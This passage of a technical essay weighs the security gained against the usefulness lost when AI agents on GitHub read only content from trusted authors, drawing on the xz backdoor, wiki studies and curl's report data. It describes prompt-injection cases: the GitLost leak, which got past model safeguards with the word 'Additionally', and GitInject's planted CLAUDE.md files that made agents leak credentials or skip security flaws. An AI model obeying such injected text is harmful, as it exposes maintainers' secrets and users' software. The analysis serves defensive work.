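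Tan's restricted access partly limited the damage. Collin, writing as Larhzu, explains in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024) that Tan only ever had access to what the project kept on GitHub. Collin alone controlled the main website and the project's older code server, and could move xz back there after the attack.

Joining an organisation on GitHub currently moves an author directly from unapproved to approved. A gate for agents could add more steps by granting separate permissions to have one's comments read, start an agent, and approve other people's text for it. A new member doesn't need all three on the first day. If GitHub reports authors' present categories, a promotion also applies to everything they wrote before it. An attacker could leave instructions in a thread as an outsider, and agents would be able to see them once the attacker was promoted. A gate could avoid this by using the author's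 standing at the time of writing.

#### Several approvers

Tan signed the backdoored releases with Tan's own key, and the signatures were valid. A signature shows who published something, so it gives no protection when the trusted publisher is the attacker. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests that xz could have required two of three people to sign each release. The researchers tested their signing scheme in simulated games, but their application of it to xz was only theoretical.

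The rule would have forced Tan to deceive or recruit a second signer, but it's less clear that a second signer would have noticed anything. Collin reworked the Jansen patch that the backdoor later depended on. In February 2024 Tan disabled a security feature by adding a typo to a test program, and the *Timeline* reports that Collin is listed as the committer. Collin probably missed the typo, although Tan could have forged the committer entry.

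The release archive was even harder to check because the modified build script was not in the public code. A second approver would have had to build the archive independently and compare it with the released one. This check works better than another signature because it doesn't depend on either person's judgement of Tan.

Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend a second reviewer even for maintainers' own changes. Reputation farming weakens this safeguard over time, because an attacker who can get one account promoted may be able to get a second promoted. Small projects also don't have three maintainers, and xz had only one until Tan arrived.

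#### Identity checks

"Jia Tan" was presumably a pseudonym, and nobody has publicly established who used it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarises a US government meeting on software supply chains, where participants stressed the importance of knowing who develops software and how far to trust them. Ginn and Arasaratnam suggest a less formal check, in which a project periodically reviews its maintainers and asks whether anyone has met them at meetings or events.

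This kind of check would make an attack considerably harder, because an agent that can run a hundred GitHub accounts for almost nothing can't easily send a hundred people to a conference. A verified person also can't come back under a new name after abusing the project's trust.

Checking identity documents would not reveal anyone's intentions. A government or criminal group could pay someone with a real passport to do what Tan did. Many honest contributors have good reasons to stay anonymous and would leave if a project demanded documents. It seems reasonable to ask for more identification from the few people who can publish releases or approve text for a powerful agent, and none from people who report bugs.

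The check also has to verify the right thing. Apostol notes that Kai Gritun's email passed the standard tests for forged senders. Those tests check whether a message came from the mail service it names, not whether a human wrote it.

#### Limits on what small tasks can earn

Online markets have long dealt with a similar fraud. A seller builds a high rating through many small, honest sales and then cheats on a few expensive ones. Researchers call this the value imbalance problem. *ReputationPro* (2013) mentions a fraudster in California who took more than $300,000 in total.

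Suppose a seller completes 200 honest sales at $5 each and then takes $2,000 from each of three buyers without sending anything. The seller's record is still 98.5% positive. Measured by value, only 14% of the sales were honest ($1,000 of $7,000). But weighting by value exposes the fraud only after it has happened, when the seller may already have gone.

*A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) calls that last move a sudden exit. A good name deters cheating only if its owner expects to use it again. If the name brings in *b* a month, and next month's income is worth δ times as much as this month's, keeping the name is worth δ*b*/(1 − δ). With *b* at $500 and δ at 0.99, that is $49,500, so a purely selfish seller would cheat for anything more. Tan's name had no such value, because whoever was behind it could discard it.

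Cheating also takes time to affect a reputation. The first bad xz release was out for 33 days before Freund's warning, and event-stream's attacker had 78 days before being exposed. An agent can read a comment and publish a package within minutes.

ReputationPro therefore argues that a buyer should base trust on both the seller's past sales and the purchase being considered, rather than use a single score for every purchase. The Trunits model, which *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) compares with several others, limits the value of a transaction. A simple rule of this kind would forbid any sale larger than the total of the seller's earlier honest sales, so the seller above could steal at most $1,000 in the first fraud.

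Code contributions have no prices, but a project can rank tasks by how much harm they could do. Labelling issues would rank near the bottom and publishing releases at the top, and good work at one rank would earn no trust at higher ranks. Przymus and Durieux found that most of the lines Tan changed were documentation and translations, perhaps done largely with automatic tools. Under this ranking, that work would have counted for little when Collin was deciding who should publish releases. They also propose crediting automated changes to the tool rather than the person who runs it. That would stop people from earning trust with a translation program, but only if they disclose that they used one. Kai Gritun's profile, for example, didn't disclose that it was an agent.

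Even this rule might only have delayed Tan, who had published clean releases for 11 months before the backdoored one and so had a good record at that task. No rule based on past conduct can exclude someone who behaves perfectly until the attack. A project can, however, limit how much one trusted person can gain by attacking.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) takes this approach by bounding the damage that adding any dishonest user can do. The bound is too loose to deter an attacker with many accounts, so the paper suggests an entry cost that people can recover only by becoming productive members. For code, the effort of making useful contributions used to serve this purpose, but AI agents have made them easy to produce.

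The remaining term, *V*, depends mostly on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only apply labels is worth almost nothing to a farmer, even one who can break in for $825. An agent that holds the publishing token for a package with millions of users is probably worth far more than $7,000, so its owner should assume that someone will eventually take the time to earn its trust.

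## How much useful content does a gate shut out?

An issue-triage agent mainly reads what strangers write, so a gate that hides their issues leaves it little to do. One of GitHub Next's examples is a daily triage agent with the minimum set to "approved". Unless a maintainer steps in, it labels only issues from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots, most of whom could label their own. A release agent that packages merged code needs nothing from strangers, so the strictest setting hardly affects it.

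| Task | Who writes what the agent needs | Effect of hiding everyone without a role |
|---|---|---|
| Research across forums | Almost entirely strangers | Leaves next to nothing |
| Issue triage | Mostly people without a role | Removes most of the work |
| Support | Users ask, and maintainers and other users answer | Removes the questions and many of the answers |
| Code review | Insiders and outsiders | Removes the changes that most need review |
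| Release | Maintainers, through merged code | Removes almost nothing |

GitHub Next suggests the merged level for code review, but an agent at that level can't read any open pull request, even a maintainer's.

### Who files the reports

For *How Do Developers Deal with Security Issue Reports on GitHub?*, Bühlmann and Ghafari (2021) downloaded 249,043 issues from 182 Java projects in April 2020 and recorded each author's category. The projects had labelled 3,493 of the issues as security problems. GitHub's filter uses almost the same categories, so the results give a rough idea of what an agent using it would see.

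| Minimum level | Ordinary issues visible | Security issues visible |
|---|---|---|
| approved (default) | 31.1% | 37.5% |
| unapproved | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| none | 100% | 100% |

At the default setting, the agent misses more than two-thirds of ordinary issues. Lowering the minimum to unapproved doubles what it sees, but the gate still hides a fifth of the security issues.

A gate may have hidden more useful reports at the time of filing than these figures show. If GitHub returned each author's category as of the download date, someone who reported a bug as a stranger and later contributed a patch would count as a contributor. The figures also leave out vulnerabilities that people reported privately. But projects rejected outsiders' security reports about twice as often as other people's, so the reports a gate would hide were less useful on average.

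*Patterns of Effort Contribution and Demand and User Classification* (2019) covers 4,433 popular npm packages and finds that 68% of participants had filed issues but never submitted a pull request. GitHub's filter would probably keep most of them at its lowest ordinary level. About half of all participants had filed only one issue, and hiding them would exclude about 11% of all issues.

### What one-time contributors add

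Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa (2016), in *More Common Than You Think*, studied 275 popular projects and found that 49% of contributors had made exactly one commit. Those commits were only 1.7% of all commits, but many were useful. In a sample of 384 of them, about 30% fixed bugs, 19% added features and 29% corrected spelling or grammar.

The share of commits made by one-time contributors varied widely between projects. It was 11.6% for Capistrano, a tool for deploying software, but only 0.01% for the Ruby programming language. Maintainers can therefore learn more from their own project's history than from the average across projects.

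Newer evidence from the Rust programming language also suggests that one-time contributors do substantial work. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024) found that 44.7% of commits from one-time volunteers added or fixed functionality, compared with about 70% of those from one-time contributors paid by a company. An engineer who fixes the one bug affecting their employer may be a skilled programmer with no history in the project.

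Both studies count code that projects accepted, so GitHub's filter would now let it through. But the default setting would have hidden these contributions while the pull requests were open, when a review agent could have helped.

### What happened when wikis began requiring accounts

The best evidence on excluding unknown authors comes from *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020), a study of 136 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). Many of them covered games, television and other fan subjects. Anyone could edit these wikis without an account until Wikia began requiring one, at the request or with the consent of each wiki's administrators.

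Hill and Shaw compared each wiki with itself in the eight weeks before and after the change. Their model, slightly simplified, is

log(expected weekly count) = τ × *R* + the wiki's own level and trend

where *R* is 1 once the wiki requires accounts and 0 before. The requirement therefore multiplies the count by e^τ. For edits that someone later reverted (undid completely), τ was −1.477, and e^(−1.477) is about 0.23, a fall of 77%. The table gives the model's estimates for a typical wiki.

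| Weekly measure | τ | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts making their first edit | 0.201 | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Reverted edits | −1.477 | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | −0.412 | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting words | −0.586 | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

"Lasting words" counts each word once for every later version of the page that keeps it, up to seven versions, so text that other editors soon replace counts for little.

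The requirement stopped most of the vandalism, but the wiki lost 208 good edits a week to avoid 34 bad ones, or about six good edits for each bad one. (Hill and Shaw put the ratio at seven.) Bad edits fell by a much larger percentage than good ones, but most of the lost edits were good because bad edits had been only 7% of the total.

People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the new rule didn't affect them directly. The coefficient for their unreverted edits, −0.455, corresponds to a fall of 37%. Hill and Shaw think that edits from strangers, even poor ones, prompt regular members to improve a page.

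Unreverted edits fell on 86 wikis and rose on 50, and the increase in new accounts was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the largest wikis. These wikis' administrators had chosen to require accounts, so other wikis might respond differently. Hill and Shaw mention an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study with a similar result, a 25–30% drop in productivity when a site asked contributors to register.

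#### How far this applies to agents

A content gate should discourage people less than the wikis' rule did. It hides a comment from the agent but leaves it on the site, where people can still read and answer it. The comment's author may never know about the gate.

A role-based gate shuts out a larger share of content than Wikia's account requirement did. Anyone could open a Wikia account, and about two-thirds of the good edits continued after accounts were required. Strangers can't sign themselves up as collaborators, so a role-based gate hides everything they write from the agent until a maintainer approves it.

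The possible harm also differs, because vandalism is easy to undo, whereas a successful injection could expose a publishing token. Hill and Shaw acknowledge that the trade could be worthwhile if each bad contribution did enough damage. Losing six good comments to stop one theft would be worth it, but most bad comments are just mistaken or off-topic. A project therefore can't use their ratio to decide whether to adopt a gate.

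The wiki study applies most directly to rules that stop people from contributing at all, such as closing every pull request from someone who isn't on a Vouch list.

### Losses that counts miss

#### The first report of a fault

Thirty reports of the same crash are worth little more than one, so the number of hidden reports can be misleading. Suppose a gate hides a share *s* of reports, and *k* people independently report a fault. The agent sees at least one report with probability

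1 − *s*ᵏ

According to Bühlmann and Ghafari's figures, *s* is 0.689 for ordinary issues at the default setting. The agent has a 98% chance of learning about a fault that ten people report, but only a 31% chance if one person reports it. It also learns about faults later, because on average the first visible report is about the third to arrive (1/0.311 ≈ 3.2).

Reports aren't really independent. If a fault affects only old computers and every maintainer uses a new one, all the reports may come from outsiders.

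#### Corrections

Suppose a maintainer writes that version 2.4 fixed a crash, and three users reply that it still crashes. At the default setting, an agent sees only the maintainer's comment. Its information is then wrong as well as incomplete, and it may close the issue.

Outsiders also check maintainers' security fixes. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he writes that when curl announces fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for mistakes or omissions in them. Since late October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues, partly to get this scrutiny before a release. An agent with a default content gate would miss reports and corrections from people without a role in curl, unless a maintainer approved them.

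#### Newcomers who leave

Newcomers were already finding it harder to get work accepted. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) examined tasks that projects had marked for beginners. Projects merged 61.9% of newcomers' pull requests for these tasks in the study's second year and 42.2% in the fourth. Nothing suggests that gates on agents caused this. But if a project relies on an agent to answer first-time contributors and the gate hides their messages, they may get no reply and give up, and the project would lose their later work too.

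#### Influence concentrated in insiders

In Bühlmann and Ghafari's data, core members filed 31% of ordinary issues. At the default setting, an agent would read only core members' issues. If it then ranked bugs by how many people had reported them, a problem that annoyed two maintainers could rank above one that stopped 50 users from working.

Companies might gain influence too. In the npm study, the 31% of users who disclosed a company affiliation made almost 57% of the pull requests. If these users are also more likely to hold roles, a gate would give their employers' priorities more weight.

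### When outsiders' text is mostly noise

A gate shuts out less useful content when most of what strangers write is useless, as in curl's security inbox in 2025. Stenberg had earlier found that about one report in six described a real vulnerability, according to LWN. By 2025 the share had fallen below 5% as people sent in AI-written reports, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. One of these reports described an attack on a function that didn't exist and included a fake debugging session.

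curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026. Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, cited curl that month as evidence that AI was overwhelming open-source projects with junk.

That picture was out of date by April, when curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025 and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Together, these figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities a month. Many of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring, even though people used AI for all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months.

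Better models probably explain much of the improvement. Ending the payments may have helped, but people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

A gate that hid every outside report in 2025 would have removed at least 19 worthless or mistaken reports for each real vulnerability. By April it would have removed only five or six other reports for each real vulnerability, and many of those would have been useful too. Even with the same rules, a much larger share of the hidden reports would have been useful, so a project needs to keep checking what its gate hides.

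Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, reports more than 50 public submissions since the policy changed. Anthropic also sent 45 findings from its own scan of curl. Stenberg considered five of them vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs. He imported these findings into GitHub, so the filter would admit them if they appear under a maintainer's account. It would have hidden them if an outsider had posted them directly.

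#### Pull requests

Pull requests haven't improved in the same way. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, describes a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests of uneven quality. curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. This reduces the volume without hiding what any newcomer writes.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as AI slop. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories up to the end of July 2026. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to a peak of 342 in May 2026. Projects merged 0.6% of the 1,786.

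Maintainers had flagged these pull requests as bad, so the low number of merges is expected and doesn't show that strangers' pull requests are generally worthless. Two projects also accounted for 42% of the cases. The real number of bad pull requests is probably much higher, because many projects don't mark them this way.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* compares 2025 with a forecast based on the previous two years. Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, and the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that they merged was 18% below the forecast. But the published figures imply that projects still merged roughly 40% of one-time contributors' pull requests, so a gate that hid them all would have removed a great deal of good work.

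Some projects have shut out all outside code. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* says GitHub now lets maintainers disable pull requests or allow only collaborators to open issues. It gives the database project SQLite as an example of a middle course, because SQLite accepts bug reports but no outside code. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) lists other restrictions, such as requiring approval before someone can contribute, and leaves their effect on legitimate contributors to future research.

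Projects can also check the submission instead of its author. AutoGPT, which makes software for building agents, requires a test plan and enough automated tests. Its founding AI engineer, Nicholas Tindle, told GitHub that pull requests there now almost always work, although many don't fit the project's plans. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, 73% of 229 practitioners said they were likely to tighten automated tests, while 39% said they were likely to base trust on verified identity or endorsements.

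Tests can reject broken code, but they won't stop an injection in the description of a working patch. A content gate can keep an outsider's injection from the agent, but it leaves poor submissions in the maintainers' queue and prevents a triage agent from helping to sort them.

### The cost of approving items by hand

Maintainers can recover useful text by adding approval labels. If a project receives 40 outside items a day and each takes 30 seconds to approve, approval takes 20 minutes a day. That adds up to about 122 hours a year, or three full working weeks, which is a lot for a volunteer. A small project with two outside items a day would need only a minute a day.

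At an ordinary pace, a person can read about 120 words in 30 seconds. That is enough for a short bug report, but Stenberg says that security reports to curl are now hundreds of lines long. If four of the 40 items take five minutes each, the daily total rises from 20 minutes to 38.

The maintainer checks only whether the text is safe for the agent to read, not whether it is correct. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that reviewing one security report can take two to eight hours. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gives a range of hours to days and says better reports take longer. curl was receiving about ten reports a day in late October, so fully checking each one before an agent saw it would take at least 20 hours a day and leave the agent little to do.

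Approval also delays content. If items arrive evenly and a maintainer reviews them once a day, each waits 12 hours on average. That hardly matters for a feature request, but it could matter a lot for a report that the latest release is deleting users' files.

A project can reduce the work by lowering the minimum to `unapproved`, so that items from past contributors no longer need approval. If the 40 items have the same mix of authors as Bühlmann and Ghafari's ordinary issues, about 20 still need approval, which takes ten minutes a day. The project then accepts the risk that someone became a past contributor with one accepted patch.

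Approving items by hand protects the agent only if maintainers keep reading them. Someone who has approved 39 harmless items may barely look at the fortieth. A project whose maintainers approve everything without reading it still has the delay but has lost most of the protection.

### Measuring the loss from filter logs

A project can use the filter's logs to estimate how much useful text it is losing. GitHub also gives a count for each run, broken down by tool and user. These counts are only a starting point, because an agent that requests the same thread five times may log the same hidden comment five times. A better measurement would take four steps:

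1. List each hidden item once, with its author's category and the task the agent was doing.
2. Draw a random sample and have a person judge whether each item would have helped with that task.
3. Run the agent again on some of the same tasks with the hidden items included, in a copy of the project without real credentials or the ability to post.
4. Compare the results, for example by checking whether the agent found the right cause of a bug.

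Suppose the filter hides 1,200 different items in a month, and a reviewer judges 30 of a random 200 to be useful. The estimated share of useful items is 15%, with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points, or roughly 120 to 240 useful items a month. The project should also sample each task separately, since a low average across tasks could hide a large loss in triage.

The third step matters because hiding a useful comment may not change the agent's result. If a maintainer has already posted the same error message, the agent may do just as well without a stranger's copy. But hiding a single correction can reverse the agent's answer.

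GitHub Next gives no figures for how much content its filter hides or how much of that content would have been useful. The nearest comparison is a software-package test by Louck and colleagues. Deleting every description in that test changed about a fifth of the agent's choices between honestly described packages, but the new choices were not necessarily worse.

The same sample is much less informative about the attacks the gate prevents. Even if none of the 200 items contains an injection, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 18 of the month's 1,200 hidden items. The logs also don't include reports that people never wrote because nobody had answered their last one.

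## When is the added security worth the lost usefulness?

A project can answer this separately for each class of authors, such as past contributors or complete strangers. It compares what the agent gains from reading their text with what attacks hidden in that text are likely to cost. Let *B* be the useful value of the class's text per month, *a* the number of attacks to expect from the class per month, *s* the chance that one attack succeeds, and *L* the loss if it does. The project should admit the class when

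*B* > *a* × *s* × *L*

Suppose two agents could read strangers' issues in the same public repository, and *B* is $500 and *a* is 2 for both. The dollar values in this and the following examples are illustrative.

| | Labelling agent | Release agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Apply labels from a fixed list | Publish new versions |
| *s* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| *L* | $200 | $500,000 |
| Expected monthly loss | $40 | $10,000 |
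| Decision | Admit strangers | Exclude strangers |

An attack is one-tenth as likely to succeed against the release agent as against the labelling agent, but the expected loss is 250 times as large. This is because fooling the release agent could send malware to every user, while fooling the labelling agent means somebody spends an afternoon relabelling. A *B* of $500 is also a high estimate for a release agent, which needs almost no content from strangers.

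The decision about the labelling agent hardly depends on *s*. Even if every attack succeeded, two attacks a month would cost $400, which is less than $500. For the release agent, *s* would have to be below 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. A tester would need about 6,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident of that, and real attackers might be more inventive than the tester.

### What the rule leaves out

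Attackers respond to the gate, so changing it changes *a*. Suppose a code-editing agent has *s* at 5%, *L* at $20,000 and *B* at $500 for past contributors. If contributors send one attack every ten months, the expected loss is $100 a month and the project should admit them. If the project then shuts out strangers, who had been sending two attacks a month, a quarter of those attackers might get a typo fix accepted and try again as contributors. That would raise *a* for contributors from 0.1 to 0.6 and the expected loss to $600, so the project should exclude them too.

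The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns about the same trick in ordinary automation. One GitHub setting requires a maintainer to approve workflow runs only for first-time contributors, so an attacker can get one harmless fix accepted and then submit malicious code that runs without approval. OWASP recommends requiring approval for everyone outside the project.

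The rule also uses averages, and attacks often arrive together. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, reports that the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious posts in 61 public repositories. Most appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September. They carried hidden shell commands aimed at ordinary automation, and Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but the script that posted them could also have posted prompt injections. If an organisation runs the labelling agent in 100 repositories, its expected loss is $4,000 a month, but a single message that works on all of them would cost $20,000 within the hour.

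An average can also hide a loss that a project could not survive. A volunteer project can't absorb a $500,000 loss, however rare. Users would bear much of that loss despite having no say in the decision, and maintainers should still count the users' share in *L*.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody has good values for *a*, *s* or *L*. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) is apparently the first measurement of prompt injection on a code-hosting site. It found that hidden text addressed to AI tools mostly comes from projects directing their own agents, so counting such text would greatly overstate *a*. GPT-5.4's jump from 0.3% to 33.3% under adapted attacks suggests that *s* depends on the attacker's effort as well as the model.

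### Making the loss smaller

A project has more control over *L* than over the other terms. Suppose the release agent can only prepare a draft, which a maintainer checks and publishes. If that reduces *L* from $500,000 to $5,000, the expected loss falls to $100 a month and the project can let the agent read strangers' issues. With the other values unchanged, it can do so whenever *L* is below $25,000.

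Reducing *L* usually lowers *a* too, because attackers have less to gain. It also makes mistakes about *s* less harmful, as with the labelling agent. It therefore makes sense to decide what the agent can do before deciding whose content it can read.

### How GitHub limits its agents

GitHub's Agentic Workflows service left its preview stage on 28 October 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. Its designers assumed that attackers would sometimes hijack the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* and GitHub's *Security Architecture* describe what happens in a run:

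1. **Cleaning.** Ordinary code processes the text that started the run. It disables HTML tags and mentions of other users, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts very long text.
2. **Isolated execution.** The agent runs in a container, a walled-off environment that shows it only part of the machine.
3. **Restricted network.** A firewall lets the agent reach only the internet domains on a list.
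4. **No secrets.** Separate containers hold the credentials for GitHub and for the language model. The agent sends requests through them and never receives the credentials.
5. **Proposed writes.** The agent can read from GitHub but can't change anything there. It saves each comment, label or pull request as a proposal.
6. **A separate check.** When the agent has finished, another job looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code in the proposals. This job has no write access either.
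7. **Limited writing.** If the check passes, a further job makes the changes. It allows only the kinds of change that the workflow's author listed, up to a set number, such as three pull requests per run.

Most of these steps work without recognising an attack. If the author has allowed only labels, the last job will not open a pull request, whatever the agent has read. The separate check, however, relies on a model. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this is by default the same AI engine that the agent uses, so wording that manipulates one may well manipulate the other. The check fails safely, since an error stops the proposed changes, but it can also block legitimate work through false alarms.

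GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between keeping secrets from the agent and keeping it useful. Coding agents need compilers and other programs on the host machine, and many break in a bare container. GitHub therefore gives the agent read-only access to most of the machine's files and hides selected folders.

These protections depend on how a project configures its workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they don't cover write permissions a project grants directly or custom jobs it adds.

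#### What GitLost got past

In Levi's GitLost demonstration, a public issue led an agent to reveal private data despite limits like these. According to an account of the configuration Levi used, the workflow file granted only read permissions, and the only kind of write it allowed was a comment. But the researchers had separately given the agent a token that could also read a private repository. The issue contained a request for the README files from two repositories, one of them private, and the agent posted both in a public comment.

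The limit on writing worked as designed. It allowed comments, and no rule checked where their contents came from. The model-based safeguards should have caught the request, but Levi got past them by starting it with "Additionally".

Developers who replied to the demonstration objected that the researchers had chosen the broad token themselves. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* similarly attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions, along with a weak guardrail. The objection is fair, since a token limited to one repository would have prevented the leak. But other organisations may well make the same choice for convenience. A project estimating *L* for an agent that can only comment has to consider everything the agent can read.

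### GitInject: attacks on live workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of defences. Its program creates a temporary public repository, installs a real workflow, and opens a pull request or issue containing an attack. GitHub then runs the agent as it would for any project. Afterwards the program checks the result, such as whether a token appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository.

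The researchers tested five GitHub workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, in set-ups where an outsider's contribution starts the agent without a person's approval. They ran each attack five times on each model they tried it with. The five workflows did not include GitHub's Agentic Workflows service.

| Attack | Number of attacks | Models it worked on |
|---|---|---|
| A configuration file tells the agent to reveal a credential | 3 | 7 of 9 |
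| A configuration file tells the agent to overlook a security flaw | 3 | 7 of 9 |
| A pull request's description asks for a credential | 1 | 1 of 9 |
| A pull request's description tells the agent to overlook a flaw | 1 | 3 of 9 |
| An issue asks for a credential | 1 | 0 of 7 |
| An issue asks for a list of private repositories | 1 | 1 of 7 |
| A huge description runs up the owner's bill | 1 | 3 of 3 |

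Configuration files were the most effective route because the agents treat them as the owner's instructions. Claude Code, for example, loads a file called CLAUDE.md. A workflow that downloads a stranger's proposed changes for review can also download the stranger's version of that file, which the agent then treats as if the owner had written it.

In one test, a pull request added insecure code for comparing security tokens, with a note in its CLAUDE.md that another team reviewed that kind of code. Two older Claude models left the flaw out of their reviews, though Claude had reported it when the file was absent. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the configuration-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, so maintainers can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

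GitHub has tightened some defaults since these attacks became public in June. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitHub's standard download step no longer fetches outsiders' code in certain workflows that hold secrets. GitHub also scheduled a default block, enforced from 2 December 2026, on the event that starts many of those workflows in public repositories. The Gemini tests used that event, so those attacks would probably fail under the new defaults. But the Claude and Codex tests used a different event, and GitHub (2026) notes that its change to the download step doesn't cover workflows started by a comment.

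#### Which defences held

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five harmless review tasks to see how much each defence reduced the agents' usefulness.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the GitHub token with the downloaded code | 5 | 6 |
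| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including CLAUDE.md | 4 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Author filter | 4 | 0 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 | 2 |
| Those three measures plus the author filter | 3 | 0 |

The author filter was the only single defence that stopped all nine attacks. It was a trigger gate, which refused to start a review for anyone outside a trusted list. The researchers acknowledge that this result was almost guaranteed, because all nine attacks came from people outside that list. They didn't test a stolen account, a farmed reputation or a content gate. A malicious configuration file that a maintainer had already merged would also have got past the filter.

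The filter's usefulness score also depends on the test. It presumably fell by only one because most of the harmless tasks didn't depend on outsiders. A project that mainly wants reviews of outsiders' pull requests would lose most of the benefit.

Letting the agent advise but not merge lowers *L*, because a misleading review does less harm if a person still decides whether to merge. The table doesn't show this benefit because it counts successful attacks, which measure *s*, and all nine still worked. The restriction doesn't help with a leaked credential, since the agent can leak one in a comment.

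#### How uncertain the success rates are

Five runs are too few to measure *s* precisely. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that five failed attacks in five runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to 43.4%. For the release agent in the earlier example, that rate would raise the expected monthly loss from $10,000 to $434,000.

Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on who the attacker is. In another test, the researchers worked from the repository owner's account and hid commands in an error message, and the agent moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they tried it from an outsider's copy of the project, the workflow never started, because it needed a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case. A simulation without that detail would have wrongly shown that outsiders could exploit a serious vulnerability. *s* therefore has to be estimated for each class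 of authors, ideally on the real system.

### Four ways to set up an agent

Projects can combine gates and limits in several ways. The table compares four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Security | Usefulness | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | Blocks strangers, but not stolen or farmed accounts | Good for releases, poor for triage and support | Low |
| Open agent with few powers | Attacks may succeed but do little damage | Good for sorting, but can't fix code | Low |
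| Two agents divided by trust and power | Good if little text passes between them | Good for sorting, with some code work | High |
| Item-by-item approval | Depends on how carefully people read | Good, but with delays | Grows with the number of items |

#### A strict gate

A strict gate suits an agent that needs dangerous permissions and learns little from outsiders. The gate takes little work beyond keeping the list of trusted people short. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a preview of central rules that act only as a trigger gate, controlling who may start workflows. An organisation can apply them to all its repositories, so one badly written workflow file no longer leaves a gap. The rules can also stop someone with write access from starting workflows. A trial mode shows what a rule would have blocked before it takes effect, which helps a project estimate how much usefulness it would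 lose.

#### An open agent with few powers

For triage, an open agent with few powers is usually the better choice, because the worst likely outcomes are wrong labels and a large bill. Isbarov and colleagues found that a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows could cost the owner $1.11 in model fees, so 100 of them could cost $111.

GitHub lets a project limit how often a workflow runs and gives five runs an hour as an example. An attacker who used every run at $1.11 each could still cost the project $133 a day, or about $4,000 a month. That is far more than the $200 loss in the labelling example, so the project also needs a limit on total spending.

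#### Two agents divided by trust and power

GitHub recommends dividing the work between agents in busy public repositories. A triage agent called Repo Assist reads new issues and pull requests but can only label or comment. Agents that change code read only approved or merged material. GitHub says Repo Assist sees everything, but the minimum level GitHub suggests for it, "unapproved", would still hide anything written by authors in the lowest category.

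The weak point is what the triage agent passes to the more powerful one. A label from a fixed list is much safer than a written summary, which could repeat an injection. But the list should not include the filter's approval labels. GitHub Next describes a maintainer adding these, while the filter's published rules mention only that the item has one. If the filter doesn't check who added the label, an injection in an issue could cause the triage agent to approve that issue.

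A project can also make this division within a single task. In the dual-LLM pattern, one model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. Another model reads that text, has no tools and only answers questions. For example, the planner might ask the other model which component a bug report concerns and then apply the matching label. An injection in the report can't add a tool call, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, but it can still make the answer wrong.

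*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) uses trust labels to choose between two models in a web browser. Trusted content goes straight to the model with tools, and other content goes to an isolated model first. An author gate could sort forum posts the same way, sending posts from low-scoring authors to the isolated model first instead of excluding them.

*Twin Agent* (2026) warns that the separation can make agents significantly less useful and doesn't suit every task. An agent fixing a bug, for instance, may have to change its plan several times as it learns more from the report. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that systems are too rigid when they build the separation permanently into their design.

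#### Item-by-item approval

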